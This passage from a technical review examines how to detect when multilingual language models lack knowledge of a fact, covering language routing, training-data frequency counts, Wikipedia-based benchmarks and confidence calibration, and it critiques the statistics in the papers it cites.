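| Qwen-turbo | 62.3% | 27.2% | 46.1% |
| ChatGLM3 | 32.5% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4 | 59.3% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
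| ChatGPT | 41.9% | 41.9% | 42.7% |
| Llama3-Chinese | 18.6% | 30.7% | 24.2% |

Llama3-Chinese, despite its name, answered questions about China better in English. Moving those questions into Chinese therefore made its answers worse.

The same happened on the two other test sets of Chinese origin, HalluQA and WebQA. The three sets give 18 combinations of a model and a test set asked in English. In 11 of them, the model was better in Chinese, and the pipeline raised accuracy every time. In six, the model was better in English, and the pipeline lowered accuracy in five of those. In the remaining one, ChatGPT on the China set, the model did equally well in both languages. The better language for the same question differs between Yi-34b and Llama3-Chinese, so a topic label can't be right for both.

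Newer models differ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that models from the United Arab Emirates scored 0.82 higher on the study's ability scale when questions about Arab culture were in Arabic rather than English, while other models scored slightly lower in Arabic. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested eight models on 49,280 questions about nine countries in seven languages, and the models often did better on questions about a culture in English than in that culture's main language. The assumption behind topic labels may be more accurate for current frontier models, since they tend to do better in a question's original language.

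### Do better answers validate the detector?

A rise in final accuracy is indirect evidence about the detector, because the gain also depends on which language the model chooses, the translation, and how much better the model is in the other language. Huang and colleagues tried to isolate the detector's effect by removing it, so that every question went to the language-selection step. They conclude that the detector improves performance as well as speed.

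The full results support the claim about speed better than the claim about accuracy. The average gain over all 60 combinations was 4.6 points both with and without the detector. GPT-4's score on HalluEval in Chinese was slightly higher without it, at 65.05%. Presumably the model often chose the original language at the selection step when a question needed no switch, which would make the detector partly redundant.

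The detector prevented some harm. The pipeline lowered Yi-34b's accuracy on the China set in Chinese from 63.6% to 57.1% without the detector, but only to 63.2% with it. Huang and colleagues compared the two versions by adding up the losses and leaving out the gains, which favors the version that switches less often.

Another of their experiments is more informative about the detector because it dropped the selection step. Every flagged question went straight to the other language, so the outcome depended on the detector's classification. The average gain rose to 5.8 points. ChatGPT scored 89.2% on TriviaQA in Chinese, close to its 90.5% in English.

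How impressive this is depends on how many questions the detector flagged. In such a test:

gain = share of questions flagged × average improvement on the flagged questions

Switching every TriviaQA question to English would have raised ChatGPT's score by about 36 points, and switching a random half would have raised it by about 18. Switching only the questions the detector flagged raised it by 34.6. In the training data, 57% of TriviaQA questions were labelled English-specific. If the detector flagged roughly that share of the test questions, it found nearly all those that benefit from switching, which would be strong evidence that it works. If it flagged almost every question, the gain shows only that ChatGPT is better at TriviaQA in English.

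The fairest comparison would be a rule that flags the same number of questions at random. Wang and colleagues used a control of this kind and found that none of the commercial routers was more accurate than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. For the language detector, the control would have to be run separately on each test set, because otherwise a detector could beat it just by recognizing which set a question came from.

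Two other features of the experiment could have inflated the gains. The detector was trained partly on questions from TriviaQA and HalluEval, so it may classify questions from those sets unusually well. The English questions were also translated into Chinese, which may have garbled some names. When the system translates a question back into English, a garbled name may become recognizable again, which would raise accuracy even if the model could recall the fact in Chinese.

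The most direct way to check the detector would be to skip the pipeline and ask the model each question in both languages. A good detector should flag many of the questions the model gets right only in the other language and few of those it gets right only in the query language. Huang and colleagues had the answers they needed for this, since they counted how often each model was right in both languages, in one or in neither. But they used the counts to motivate the method and didn't compare them with the detector's output.

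### Choosing a language from the model's uncertainty

Huang and colleagues also tested signals from the model itself, the entropy and perplexity of each question and each answer in both languages. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words, and perplexity is high when the model assigns low probability to the words in the text. They trained several standard classifiers on these numbers, using the output of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, to choose the better language for each question. None was more than 60% accurate, which they describe as no better than guessing. They attribute the result to the model's overconfidence in wrong answers.

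The experiment shows that these statistics don't predict the topic label, but it doesn't show whether they predict correct answers. The classifiers were trained on the same labelled questions as the detector, so the "right" language was the one that matched the topic. Suppose the model answers a question about China correctly and confidently in English but gets it wrong in Chinese. A classifier that chose English would help the user, but its choice would be marked wrong because English doesn't match the topic. Whether the statistics predict correct answers depends partly on the model's calibration.

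The 60% figure should also be compared with a base rate, which depends on whether the common-sense questions were included. If they were left out, always choosing English would have been 69% accurate on this dataset. If they were included as a third category, always choosing the most frequent answer would have been only 42% accurate, and 60% would be well above chance.

### Later classifiers that use the model's own results

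Several later methods also choose a language for each question, but they base the choice on how the model performs. In *Language Specific Knowledge*, Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) grouped training questions by meaning and tested each model on every group in 16 languages. For each new question, they chose the language in which the model did best on the nearest group. For a group of questions about Chinese customs, the best language was Italian, Portuguese, Russian or Chinese, depending on the model.

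Some of these choices may be due to chance, since the best of 16 noisy scores is partly luck. Agarwal and colleagues note that several languages often tied for first place. A map of languages made for one model also worked fairly well for others, which would be surprising if each model had its own distinct set of expert languages. Still, the method scored about 10% higher in relative terms than the best alternative on CultureAtlas, the set with the most varied choices. One alternative was a rule that used the main language of the country in question, which is close to a topic label.

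They also asked each model to name the best language for a question, the step that Huang and colleagues left to the model. The models often chose English. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, tended to choose Chinese on a test of social common sense and scored 60%, compared with 67% when it used English throughout. But on a test of everyday cultural knowledge, a larger Gemma model chose various languages and scored 51%, compared with 24% in English.

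Newer and larger models seem to choose a language better if they first consider where a fact comes from. When Diskind and colleagues had models do this on ECLeKTic, accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 51.0% when models were told to reason in the language of the fact's only Wikipedia article. Even a perfect label for a fact's source language may therefore not be the best guide to which language to ask in.

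Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, trained a classifier on correctness labels. For each question, a model answered once in the original language and once after translation into English. The training labels came only from questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. On a general knowledge exam in ten languages, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the following accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy |
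|---|---|
| Always use the original language | 72.5% |
| Always translate into English | 81.7% |
| Let the classifier choose | 82.3% |
| Choose the right answer whenever either is right | 88.3% |

The classifier gained only 0.6 points over always translating, out of a possible 6.6, and some of those 6.6 points come from lucky guesses that no classifier could predict. It can't replace a detector that reads only the question, because it needs both answers before it can choose. Its most useful features measured the overlap in wording between the original and translated versions. In a separate comparison, asking the model itself to choose scored 82.8%, against 84.0% for always translating.

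Correctness labels also have a weakness, because a model can answer wrongly for reasons other than missing knowledge. In Korean, accuracy was 37% with a plain prompt and 87% after translation. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of Korean training data. But a prompt that made the model plan its reasoning in Korean raised accuracy to 78%, so the plain prompt had probably caused some other failure, perhaps in the format of the answers. A classifier trained on such labels will learn to choose translation for Korean questions, which is the right decision for that prompt, but it will not have detected a lack of knowledge in Korean.

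Topic labels and measured performance can also be combined. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, used a router during training to decide in which languages a model should practice answering a question. Each language *ℓ* has a score *A* for the question's topic *t* and, if the question concerns a region *g*, a score *B* for that region. The router then picks languages with probability

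P(*ℓ*) ∝ exp((*A*<sub>*t*,*ℓ*</sub> + *B*<sub>*g*,*ℓ*</sub>) / *τ*)

where *τ* controls how strongly it favors the highest-scoring languages. After every few training steps, the scores move toward the average reward that the model's answers earned in each language. A question about Greece may therefore end up in Arabic if the model's Arabic answers turn out better. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on five test sets was 32.2%, compared with 30.4% for the same kind of training without the router. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the difference was only 0.1 points.

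Researchers still use topic labels by themselves, mostly to describe data. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) has a language model assign each question to one of 13 languages. The English label covers both questions about the United States or Britain and questions with no particular location, so it doesn't separate local topics from general ones. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) uses GPT-5.6-Terra to label questions as culturally specific or not, and tests whether cultural specificity explains why models favor documents in the language of the question. It finds no significant difference between the two groups.

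## Counting how often a fact appears in the training text

A topic label depends on someone's judgement of where a question belongs. For the few models whose developers have published the training text, researchers can instead count how often a fact appears in it. If very few Korean documents in that text mention both a writer and the town where she died, the model probably can't name the town in Korean. Liu and colleagues tested how well such counts predict what a model recalls.

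### Documents that mention both halves of a fact

Liu and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters trained mainly on English text from an open collection called Dolma. Each of their 1,197 facts has a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. The facts cover 12 relations, two of which, capitals and continents, supply 212 facts each. In each of 12 languages, the prompt contained three solved examples and then a question such as "Where is France's capital located? The answer is:". They counted a fact as recalled if the model's next ten tokens contained the object.

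The frequency of a fact in a language is the number of Dolma documents that contain both its subject and its object as they are spelled in that language. Liu and colleagues got these counts with WIMBD, a search tool for very large text collections. WIMBD uses an index that lists the documents containing each word, so it doesn't have to scan the whole collection for every fact.

The count is approximate. A document can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital, and it can state the fact with a spelling or a pronoun that the search misses. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured how much a narrower count would miss. They continued training a small English model on Persian text and tested it in Persian on 500 facts with five possible answers each. They then repeated the training with parts of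 the Persian text deleted.

| Persian text used in training | Right answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| All of it | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and object | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |
| None (English model only) | 26.0% |

More than half of the drop from 46.6% to 32.4% came from sentences that mention the subject but not the object. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model links names across neighboring sentences. Counting sentences would miss that text. Counting documents, as Liu and colleagues did, includes some of it but also includes more documents unrelated to the fact.

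Counts can also mix languages that share an alphabet. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, and the search doesn't separate documents by language, so the French count for this fact includes English documents. Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis without the facts whose names were identical in two or more of the 12 languages. This removed 283 facts in English and 254 in French but none in Arabic, and the results hardly changed.

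### What the correlation of 0.93 describes

The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through training, and 0.93 at the end. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a fact's frequency is almost enough to tell whether the model knows it.

But the correlation almost certainly describes groups of facts. OLMo answered each question once, without random sampling, so its answer about any single fact was either right or wrong. The "probability" of recall must therefore be the share of right answers among facts with similar counts, though Liu and colleagues don't explain how they formed the groups. Averaging within groups hides most of the variation that a detector has to deal with.

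A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. A model is tested on five groups of 200 facts, with the facts in each group ten times as frequent as those in the group before, and it recalls 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the groups in turn. The correlation between log frequency and recall is 1 across the five groups but only 0.20 across the 1,000 individual facts, where the AUROC of the count is 0.66. Because the model recalls less than half of even the most frequent group, the most accurate yes/no rule is to predict "not recalled" for every fact.

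The 0.93 correlation also pools all 12 languages. English facts appear more often in Dolma than Arabic ones, and OLMo recalls them more often, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between languages. The trend still appears within each language. In Russian, for example, OLMo recalled nearly every fact found in more than 1,000 documents, though very few facts were that common.

### A frequency threshold as a detector

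Liu and colleagues turned the counts into a simple detector that predicts "recalled" if a fact's frequency reaches a threshold and "not recalled" otherwise. For each language, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the facts themselves. The false negatives in the table are facts that the model recalled even though their frequency was below the threshold.

| Language | Threshold (documents) | Accuracy | False negatives |
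|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3,485 | 0.83 | 209 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 0.63 | 384 |
| Chinese | 502 | 0.75 | 296 |
| English | 108 | 0.82 | 7 |
| French | 19 | 0.64 | 134 |
| Greek | 483 | 0.84 | 190 |
| Japanese | 352 | 0.82 | 212 |
| Korean | 402 | 0.80 | 238 |
| Russian | 370 | 0.72 | 330 |
| Spanish | 12 | 0.60 | 169 |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 0.64 | 373 |
| Ukrainian | 385 | 0.79 | 248 |

They describe these accuracies as much better than random guessing. A fairer comparison is with a detector that always predicts "not recalled". Let *TP* be the number of facts above the threshold that the model recalled, *FP* the number above it that the model missed, *TN* the number below it that the model missed, and *N* the total. Then:

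- accuracy of the threshold = (*TP* + *TN*) / *N*
- accuracy of always predicting "not recalled" = (*FP* + *TN*) / *N*
- gain = (*TP* − *FP*) / *N*

The appendices give these counts for the version without identical names, where the Russian threshold is 201 and the other two are unchanged.

| | Arabic | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, recalled (*TP*) | 1 | 17 | 740 |
| Above the threshold, missed (*FP*) | 0 | 4 | 156 |
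| Below the threshold, recalled | 209 | 319 | 7 |
| Below the threshold, missed (*TN*) | 987 | 744 | 11 |
| All facts (*N*) | 1,197 | 1,084 | 914 |
| Accuracy of the threshold | 82.5% | 70.2% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "not recalled" | 82.5% | 69.0% | 18.3% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "recalled" | 17.5% | 31.0% | 81.7% |

In Arabic, only one fact reaches the threshold, so the gain in accuracy over always predicting "not recalled" is 1/1,197, or 0.08 percentage points. In Russian it is 13/1,084, or 1.2 points. In English it is 584/914, or 64 points, because the model recalls 82% of the facts and "not recalled" is usually wrong. The English threshold is only 0.4 points more accurate than always predicting "recalled". In the other nine languages, the gain over the more accurate of these two constant predictions is less than 2 points, except in Spanish, where it is 5.3.

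The accuracies in the first table therefore mostly reflect base rates. They are lowest in Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish because the model recalls between 37% and 60% of the facts in these languages, so predicting the same outcome for every fact can't be very accurate, and the threshold adds little. Liu and colleagues give a less direct explanation, attributing the low accuracies to knowledge carried over from English.

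The threshold also does not measure how many documents a model needs to learn a fact. When Liu and colleagues chose it again on thousands of random subsets of the facts, the Arabic threshold ranged from 953 to 3,485, while accuracy stayed at 0.82 or 0.83. They take the steady accuracy as a sign of robustness, but accuracy would also stay steady if nearly every fact fell below all of those thresholds.

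A high count can still indicate that the model knows a fact. In Russian, the model recalled 17 of the 21 facts above the threshold, compared with 31% of all facts. A low count is much less informative, because the model still recalled 30% of the facts below the threshold. Liu and colleagues report only the threshold results, not the AUROC of the raw counts, which would measure how well the counts rank facts.

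A practical obstacle is that counting documents that mention both Irion County and Mertzon requires already knowing that Mertzon is the answer. A system answering a user's question could instead count documents that mention the county, but this measures how well known the county is, not its capital. Or it could count documents that mention both the county and the model's own answer, but then a common misconception would get a high score.

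### Rare facts that the model recalls anyway

In Arabic, 209 of the 210 facts that OLMo recalled were below the threshold. Many facts in languages with non-Latin scripts occur in only a few Dolma documents or in none, so the model must often get the answer some other way. Liu and colleagues argue that it mostly learned these facts in English. They compared the model's hidden states for each question with those for its English translation, and the two were more similar for rare facts that the model recalled than for those it missed. Ukrainian was an exception, perhaps because it benefits more from Russian.

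These recalled rare facts are concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions. Languages written in the Latin alphabet also benefit in other relations, such as citizenship, where the Catalan "Bulgària" and the Turkish "Bulgaristan" resemble the English name.

Guessing could also explain some of this pattern. There are only a few continents, and a country's name may be enough to suggest the right one. The comparison of hidden states doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all relations. Questions about continents may have more similar hidden states across languages than questions about birthplaces.

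Oji and colleagues separated transfer from this kind of guessing by varying the wrong options. One set was drawn at random from other facts with the same relation. The other was deliberately hard, so that a question about an Iranian's birthplace offered several major Iranian cities. They deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned a fact's subject from the training text, then looked at facts that the model answered correctly in English. On facts about Persian subjects, the model chose the right Persian answer 55.2% of the time with random options but only 25.0% with hard ones. The original English model, which had no Persian training, scored 29.2% with the hard options, so the apparent transfer came from associating Persian names with Iranian places.

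For globally known subjects, the model scored 41.5% with hard options, compared with 27.4% for the English model, so some knowledge transferred. The amount depended on how often the subject appeared in the English text. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the model scored close to a model without Persian, while on those with between 100,000 and 10 million it reached 46–51%. The typical Persian subject had 284 English mentions, and the typical global one had 196,000.

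A detector based on counts should therefore look up the subject in English as well as in the query language. But even a very high English count doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Among subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, the model got 51% right when the training text included no Persian text about them, and 82% when it did.

### Why so little knowledge crosses between languages

With ordinary training text, it is hard to measure how much a document in one language helps in another, because nobody can find every mention of a fact. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this by inventing 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages and inserted documents about these facts. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100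 or 1,000 times in each language, in all 16 combinations. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fitted the following equation for each language *A*, where *N* is the number of times a fact appeared in a language:

accuracy in *A* = *α* + *β*<sub>*A*</sub>*N*<sub>*A*</sub> + *β*<sub>*B*</sub>*N*<sub>*B*</sub>

The transfer score is 100 × *β*<sub>*B*</sub>/*β*<sub>*A*</sub>, averaged over both directions. It is the value of a document in the other language as a percentage of the value of a document in the language of the question.

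For English and Arabic, in a model with 360 million parameters, a document in the other language helped 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question, so it would take about 110 such documents to help as much as one. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English and Arabic.

To rule out differences in grammar and subject matter as possible causes, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each word had a different token number in the second copy. The transfer score was −2.6%, which is zero apart from noise, so the model had learned the same language twice without connecting the two versions.

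Connecting the tokens in the two copies of English restored the transfer. When matching tokens shared 20% of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model learns for each token, the score was 8.6%. When they shared half, it was 82.7%. For real Arabic, Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace each word with an English equivalent but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, which raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%. With the dictionary shuffled, the score was 3.0%, and with Arabic words spelled in Latin letters, it was about zero. So the tokens have to share meanings, not just an alphabet. The score stayed low even with the correct dictionary, which suggests that tokens are only part of the problem.

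The scores are rough because the equation assumes every additional document helps equally, when the first few help most. Gaber and colleagues also tested simple facts about made-up entities right after pretraining, the initial training on raw text. Their results are still compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because the rare facts OLMo recalled often concern countries and religions, which appear constantly in English text, whereas no invented fact appeared more than 1,000 times in either language. Oji and colleagues also found almost no transfer below 1,000 mentions, although they counted mentions of the subject, not the fact.

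### Wikipedia as a stand-in for secret training data

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in it. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia as a substitute. It drew on articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening of each article. People checked the questions, discarded those that tested general knowledge and added missing context, so that a question about the Israeli version of *Survivor* would make sense in Korean. The 384 remaining questions were machine-translated into the other 11 languages, and people corrected the translations. One question was who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, had an article only in the German edition.

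This substitute depends on the model having seen the fact several times in the article's language, and on the fact being rare in languages without an article. The first assumption is based on developers often repeating Wikipedia in training data, and on an article suggesting that other websites in that language discuss the subject too. Neither assumption is certain. An article may exist in a thirteenth language, and editors may have added versions in the other 11 since 2023, in time for newer models to train on them.

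Goldman and colleagues report two scores. The overall score is the share of question-and-language pairs in which the model answers correctly both in that language and in the article's language. The transfer score is the same share, calculated only over questions the model answered correctly in the article's language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the article's language, shown in the last column.

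| Model | Overall | Transfer | Accuracy in the article's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

These figures give the coverage label's error rates as a detector. In the article's language, the verdict "has knowledge" would be wrong for 36% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Pro and 91% with OLMo 2 7B. In the other languages, the verdict "lacks knowledge" would be wrong for about 40% of Gemini's answers. An article in one edition is thus weak evidence of a particular model's knowledge, especially a small model's.

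Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints to test whether it had knowledge it couldn't retrieve unaided. Its overall score rose from 34.5% to 41.4% when the prompt named the language of the article, and to 47.4% when it also gave the article's title. The model therefore had some of the knowledge it had failed to retrieve without hints, although a title can also help a model recall a fact in the original language. When the prompt included the article's text in its original language, the score was 94.3%, so the model could understand the questions and translate the answers.

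Goldman and colleagues found similar scores on a second set, built from heavily viewed articles that at least one edition lacked, which suggests that any obscurity of the original articles does not explain the results. On this second set, Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 36.7% overall and 67.8% on transfer. Oji and colleagues raise a related concern, that a test limited to facts covered by one edition leaves out the widely known facts that transfer most easily between languages.

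Transfer was easier between languages with the same script. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with 20 newer models in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*. They also found a flaw in the transfer score. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time in Hindi and half the time in Hebrew. When its Hindi answer is right, its Hebrew answer will be right only half the time. The transfer score counts the other half as failures of transfer, even though the model does equally well in both languages.

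To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times per language. They fitted the line *t* = *ms* across all questions, where *s* is the share of right answers in the source language, here the language of the article, and *t* is the average share in the other languages. The slope *m* is 1 when the model does as well in the other languages as in the source language. OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters had a higher transfer score than the 20-billion version, 61 compared with 53.5, but the slope was about 0.82 for both. The larger model answered more questions correctly in the source language but was no better at transferring that knowledge to other languages.

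On ECLeKTic, the average slope was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference on school mathematics and academic multiple-choice questions. This pattern fits the evidence from Gaber and colleagues, because factual questions depend on names, and a name like Tobias Meister is spelled the same, and probably tokenized much the same, in German and Indonesian. Newer models were clearly better at transfer on the mathematics and multiple-choice tests, but Bajpai and colleagues found no such trend on ECLeKTic.

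### Facts that one edition has and another lacks

ECLeKTic can use a subject only if the other editions have no article on it. *Where's Waldo?* instead selects single facts for its WALDO dataset. It starts with edits made since 2020 to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali editions. It keeps an edit if it added a fact without removing anything, the fact was still in the article in 2026, and the linked English article didn't contain it. Only about 0.3% of the edits considered passed these filters.

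GPT-5.6-Terra then wrote matching questions in English and in the language of the edit. The researchers discarded pairs with poor translation scores, and about 12,000 pairs remained after further checks. This label is more precise than ECLeKTic's, because an English article on a Korean politician may exist and still omit the fact. But it covers only the linked article, so the fact may appear elsewhere in English Wikipedia or on an English news site.

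WALDO tests whether a model given two articles in different languages uses the one that contains a fact, not what the model has stored. For each model, the researchers kept only facts dated after its training data ended, and then only questions that it answered wrongly in both languages without the articles. The five closed models did about equally well in either query language. The three small open-weight models found the answer 12 to 18 percentage points more often when the question was in the language of the article that contained it.

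To test a detector of missing knowledge, one would have to reverse the date filter to keep facts from before the end of the training data, and ask the model the questions without giving it the articles. One could then use the Wikipedia edits to label whether each fact was covered, and compare that label with whether the model answered correctly.

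## Token probabilities and stated confidence

Counting training documents requires access to the training text and usually the right answer. A system can measure a model's confidence in its own answer without either, so it can do this for any question a user asks.

### The probability of the chosen answer

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, studied answer probabilities in eight families of small open-weight models. On a four-option question, the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D. The letter with the highest probability is its answer, and that probability is its confidence:

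confidence = max(*p*<sub>A</sub>, *p*<sub>B</sub>, *p*<sub>C</sub>, *p*<sub>D</sub>)

The evaluation used two tests with human translations. MMMLU has academic exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele has reading comprehension questions in 122 language variants. MMMLU is more relevant here because Belebele supplies the passage that contains the answer. The table shows each English MMMLU score beside the average for the 14 other languages.

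| Model | ECE, English | ECE, others | AUROC, English | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
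| Olmo 3 7B | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Models with similar calibration errors can be wrong in opposite directions. Outside English, Llama 3.1 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%. Aya, a model built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English, with an average confidence of about 77% and an accuracy of about 49%. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore tend to reject correct answers from Llama and accept wrong ones from Aya.

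The size of the ECE gap is doubtful, because some of the MMMLU figures are impossible under the usual definition, which weights each group of answers by its size. An ECE calculated that way can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. Mistral's Brier score in Bengali was 0.117, which limits its ECE to 34%, but the reported ECE is 49.7%. Zhou and colleagues seem to have given every group equal weight instead. Mistral got only 0.1% of these questions right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group is practically the same as the group's confidence. A plain average over ten groups spread evenly from 0 to 1 would then be about 50%.

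Their Belebele scores don't have this problem. On that test, Llama's ECE was 4.0% in English and averaged 10.9% over all the languages, a smaller but still clear gap. The Brier scores on MMMLU also show that Llama's confidence is less useful outside English. In English its Brier score was 0.18, compared with 0.24 for a detector that always gives the model's average accuracy as its confidence. In the other languages both scores were about 0.23, so the model's confidence was hardly better than a constant.

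Some of Llama's low confidence may not reflect a lack of knowledge. Its average confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. If the four answer letters shared all of the probability, the most likely one would always have at least 25%. The model must have assigned some probability to other tokens, perhaps the first word of a written-out answer, so its confidence partly reflects uncertainty about the answer format. Zhou and colleagues also tried scoring the full text of each option and letting the model write its answer. English kept its lead, but the ECE gap shrank from 18.5 points to 6.9 and 5.5.

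A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model can answer the questions. On Belebele, Llama got 31% right in Yorùbá, barely above chance, with an ECE of 4.4%. It got 77% and 81% right in the two written forms of Chinese, with ECEs of 31% and 24%. The ECE in Yorùbá was low because the model's confidence was about as low as its accuracy, but the AUROC was only 0.61, so the confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance.

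### Confidence from earlier layers

The confidence scores above come from the model's last layer. Zhou and colleagues also computed confidence in the model's final answer at every earlier layer, converting hidden states to words as the logit lens does. If the model finally answers B, its confidence at layer 29 is the probability that layer 29 assigns to B.

In English, Llama's calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it peaked at or after layer 24 of 32 and then got worse. The other model families and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern.

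Zhou and colleagues suggest that these late-intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share. In their account, the last layers turn this meaning into words of a particular language, and training mostly on English has suited that step to English. The explanation fits other research on where models represent meaning, and the largest gaps occurred in models whose training centered on English. But nobody tested the explanation by changing the training. The pattern could also arise if the last layer moves probability from the option letters to other tokens in languages such as Chinese.

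Their method, LACE, chooses layers separately for each language *k*:

1. Ask the model labelled questions in language *k* and compute the ECE of every layer.
2. Keep each layer *ℓ* that is better calibrated than the last layer *L*, so that ECE<sub>*ℓ*</sub> < ECE<sub>*L*</sub>.
3. For a new question, average the probabilities that these layers assign to the model's final answer.
4. Optionally, rescale the result with a function fitted to the labelled questions in that language.

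For step 4, the table uses isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to the share of right answers.

| Confidence on MMMLU | Llama: ECE | Llama: Brier | Llama: AUROC | Aya: ECE | Aya: Brier | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.230 | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.305 | 0.68 |
| Same set of layers for all languages | 11.8% | 0.202 | 0.74 | 13.1% | 0.238 | 0.69 |
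| Layers chosen by language (LACE) | 6.0% | 0.205 | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.227 | 0.68 |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.205 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.215 | 0.67 |

For Llama, the earlier layers were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Aya, they improved calibration but hardly changed the AUROC. Choosing layers by language halved Llama's ECE compared with using the same layers for every language, but made the Brier score and AUROC slightly worse.

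The comparison with ordinary rescaling somewhat favors LACE. Isotonic regression on Aya's last layer reduced the ECE to 9.2%, but Zhou and colleagues fitted one function for all languages on that layer and a separate one for each language with LACE. Fitting separate functions for the last layer too might have closed much of the difference.

LACE needs labelled questions in every language, and the main experiments used 1,000 per language. With 500, it chose nearly the same layers, but with 100 the overlap fell to about half. A small classifier that used only the confidence in each layer, and not the question's language, did about as well as LACE on mathematics problems. Probes learn directly from the hidden states.

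The gains were smaller on MKQA, a test of factual questions without answer options. LACE lowered Llama's ECE from 25.7% to 21.1% outside English but raised it from 15.5% to 18.2% in English.

### Hedges, percentages and repeated answers

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so their users need another signal. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese:

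- the probability of the chosen letter, with the four letters' probabilities adjusted to sum to 1;
- the share of ten sampled answers that agreed on the most common letter;
- a verbal hedge, such as "possibly C";
- a percentage that the model stated.

Native speakers read 80 hedged answers in each language and gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that each answer's wording seemed to imply. A program then assigned numbers to new hedges by comparing them with the most similar ones in this collection. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest hedges as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers read the strongest ones as less confident. An English scale for words like "probably" would therefore misrepresent the confidence expressed in some other languages.

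Token probabilities had the best calibration, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and finally stated percentages. The models tended to state multiples of five, and sometimes stated less than 25% even though guessing would be right 25% of the time. Asking for a hedge made the token probabilities less calibrated. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 11% with a plain prompt and 28% when the prompt included examples of hedged answers.

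Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, generally made confidence measured from token probabilities and repeated sampling better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but worse calibrated. Both can happen if tuning raises confidence in every answer but raises it more for right ones. When models stated their confidence as hedges or percentages, tuning improved calibration, partly because the tuned models were better at producing the required format. For a detector based on token probabilities, the tuned model may still be the better choice, since rescaling can correct poor calibration but not a poor ranking.

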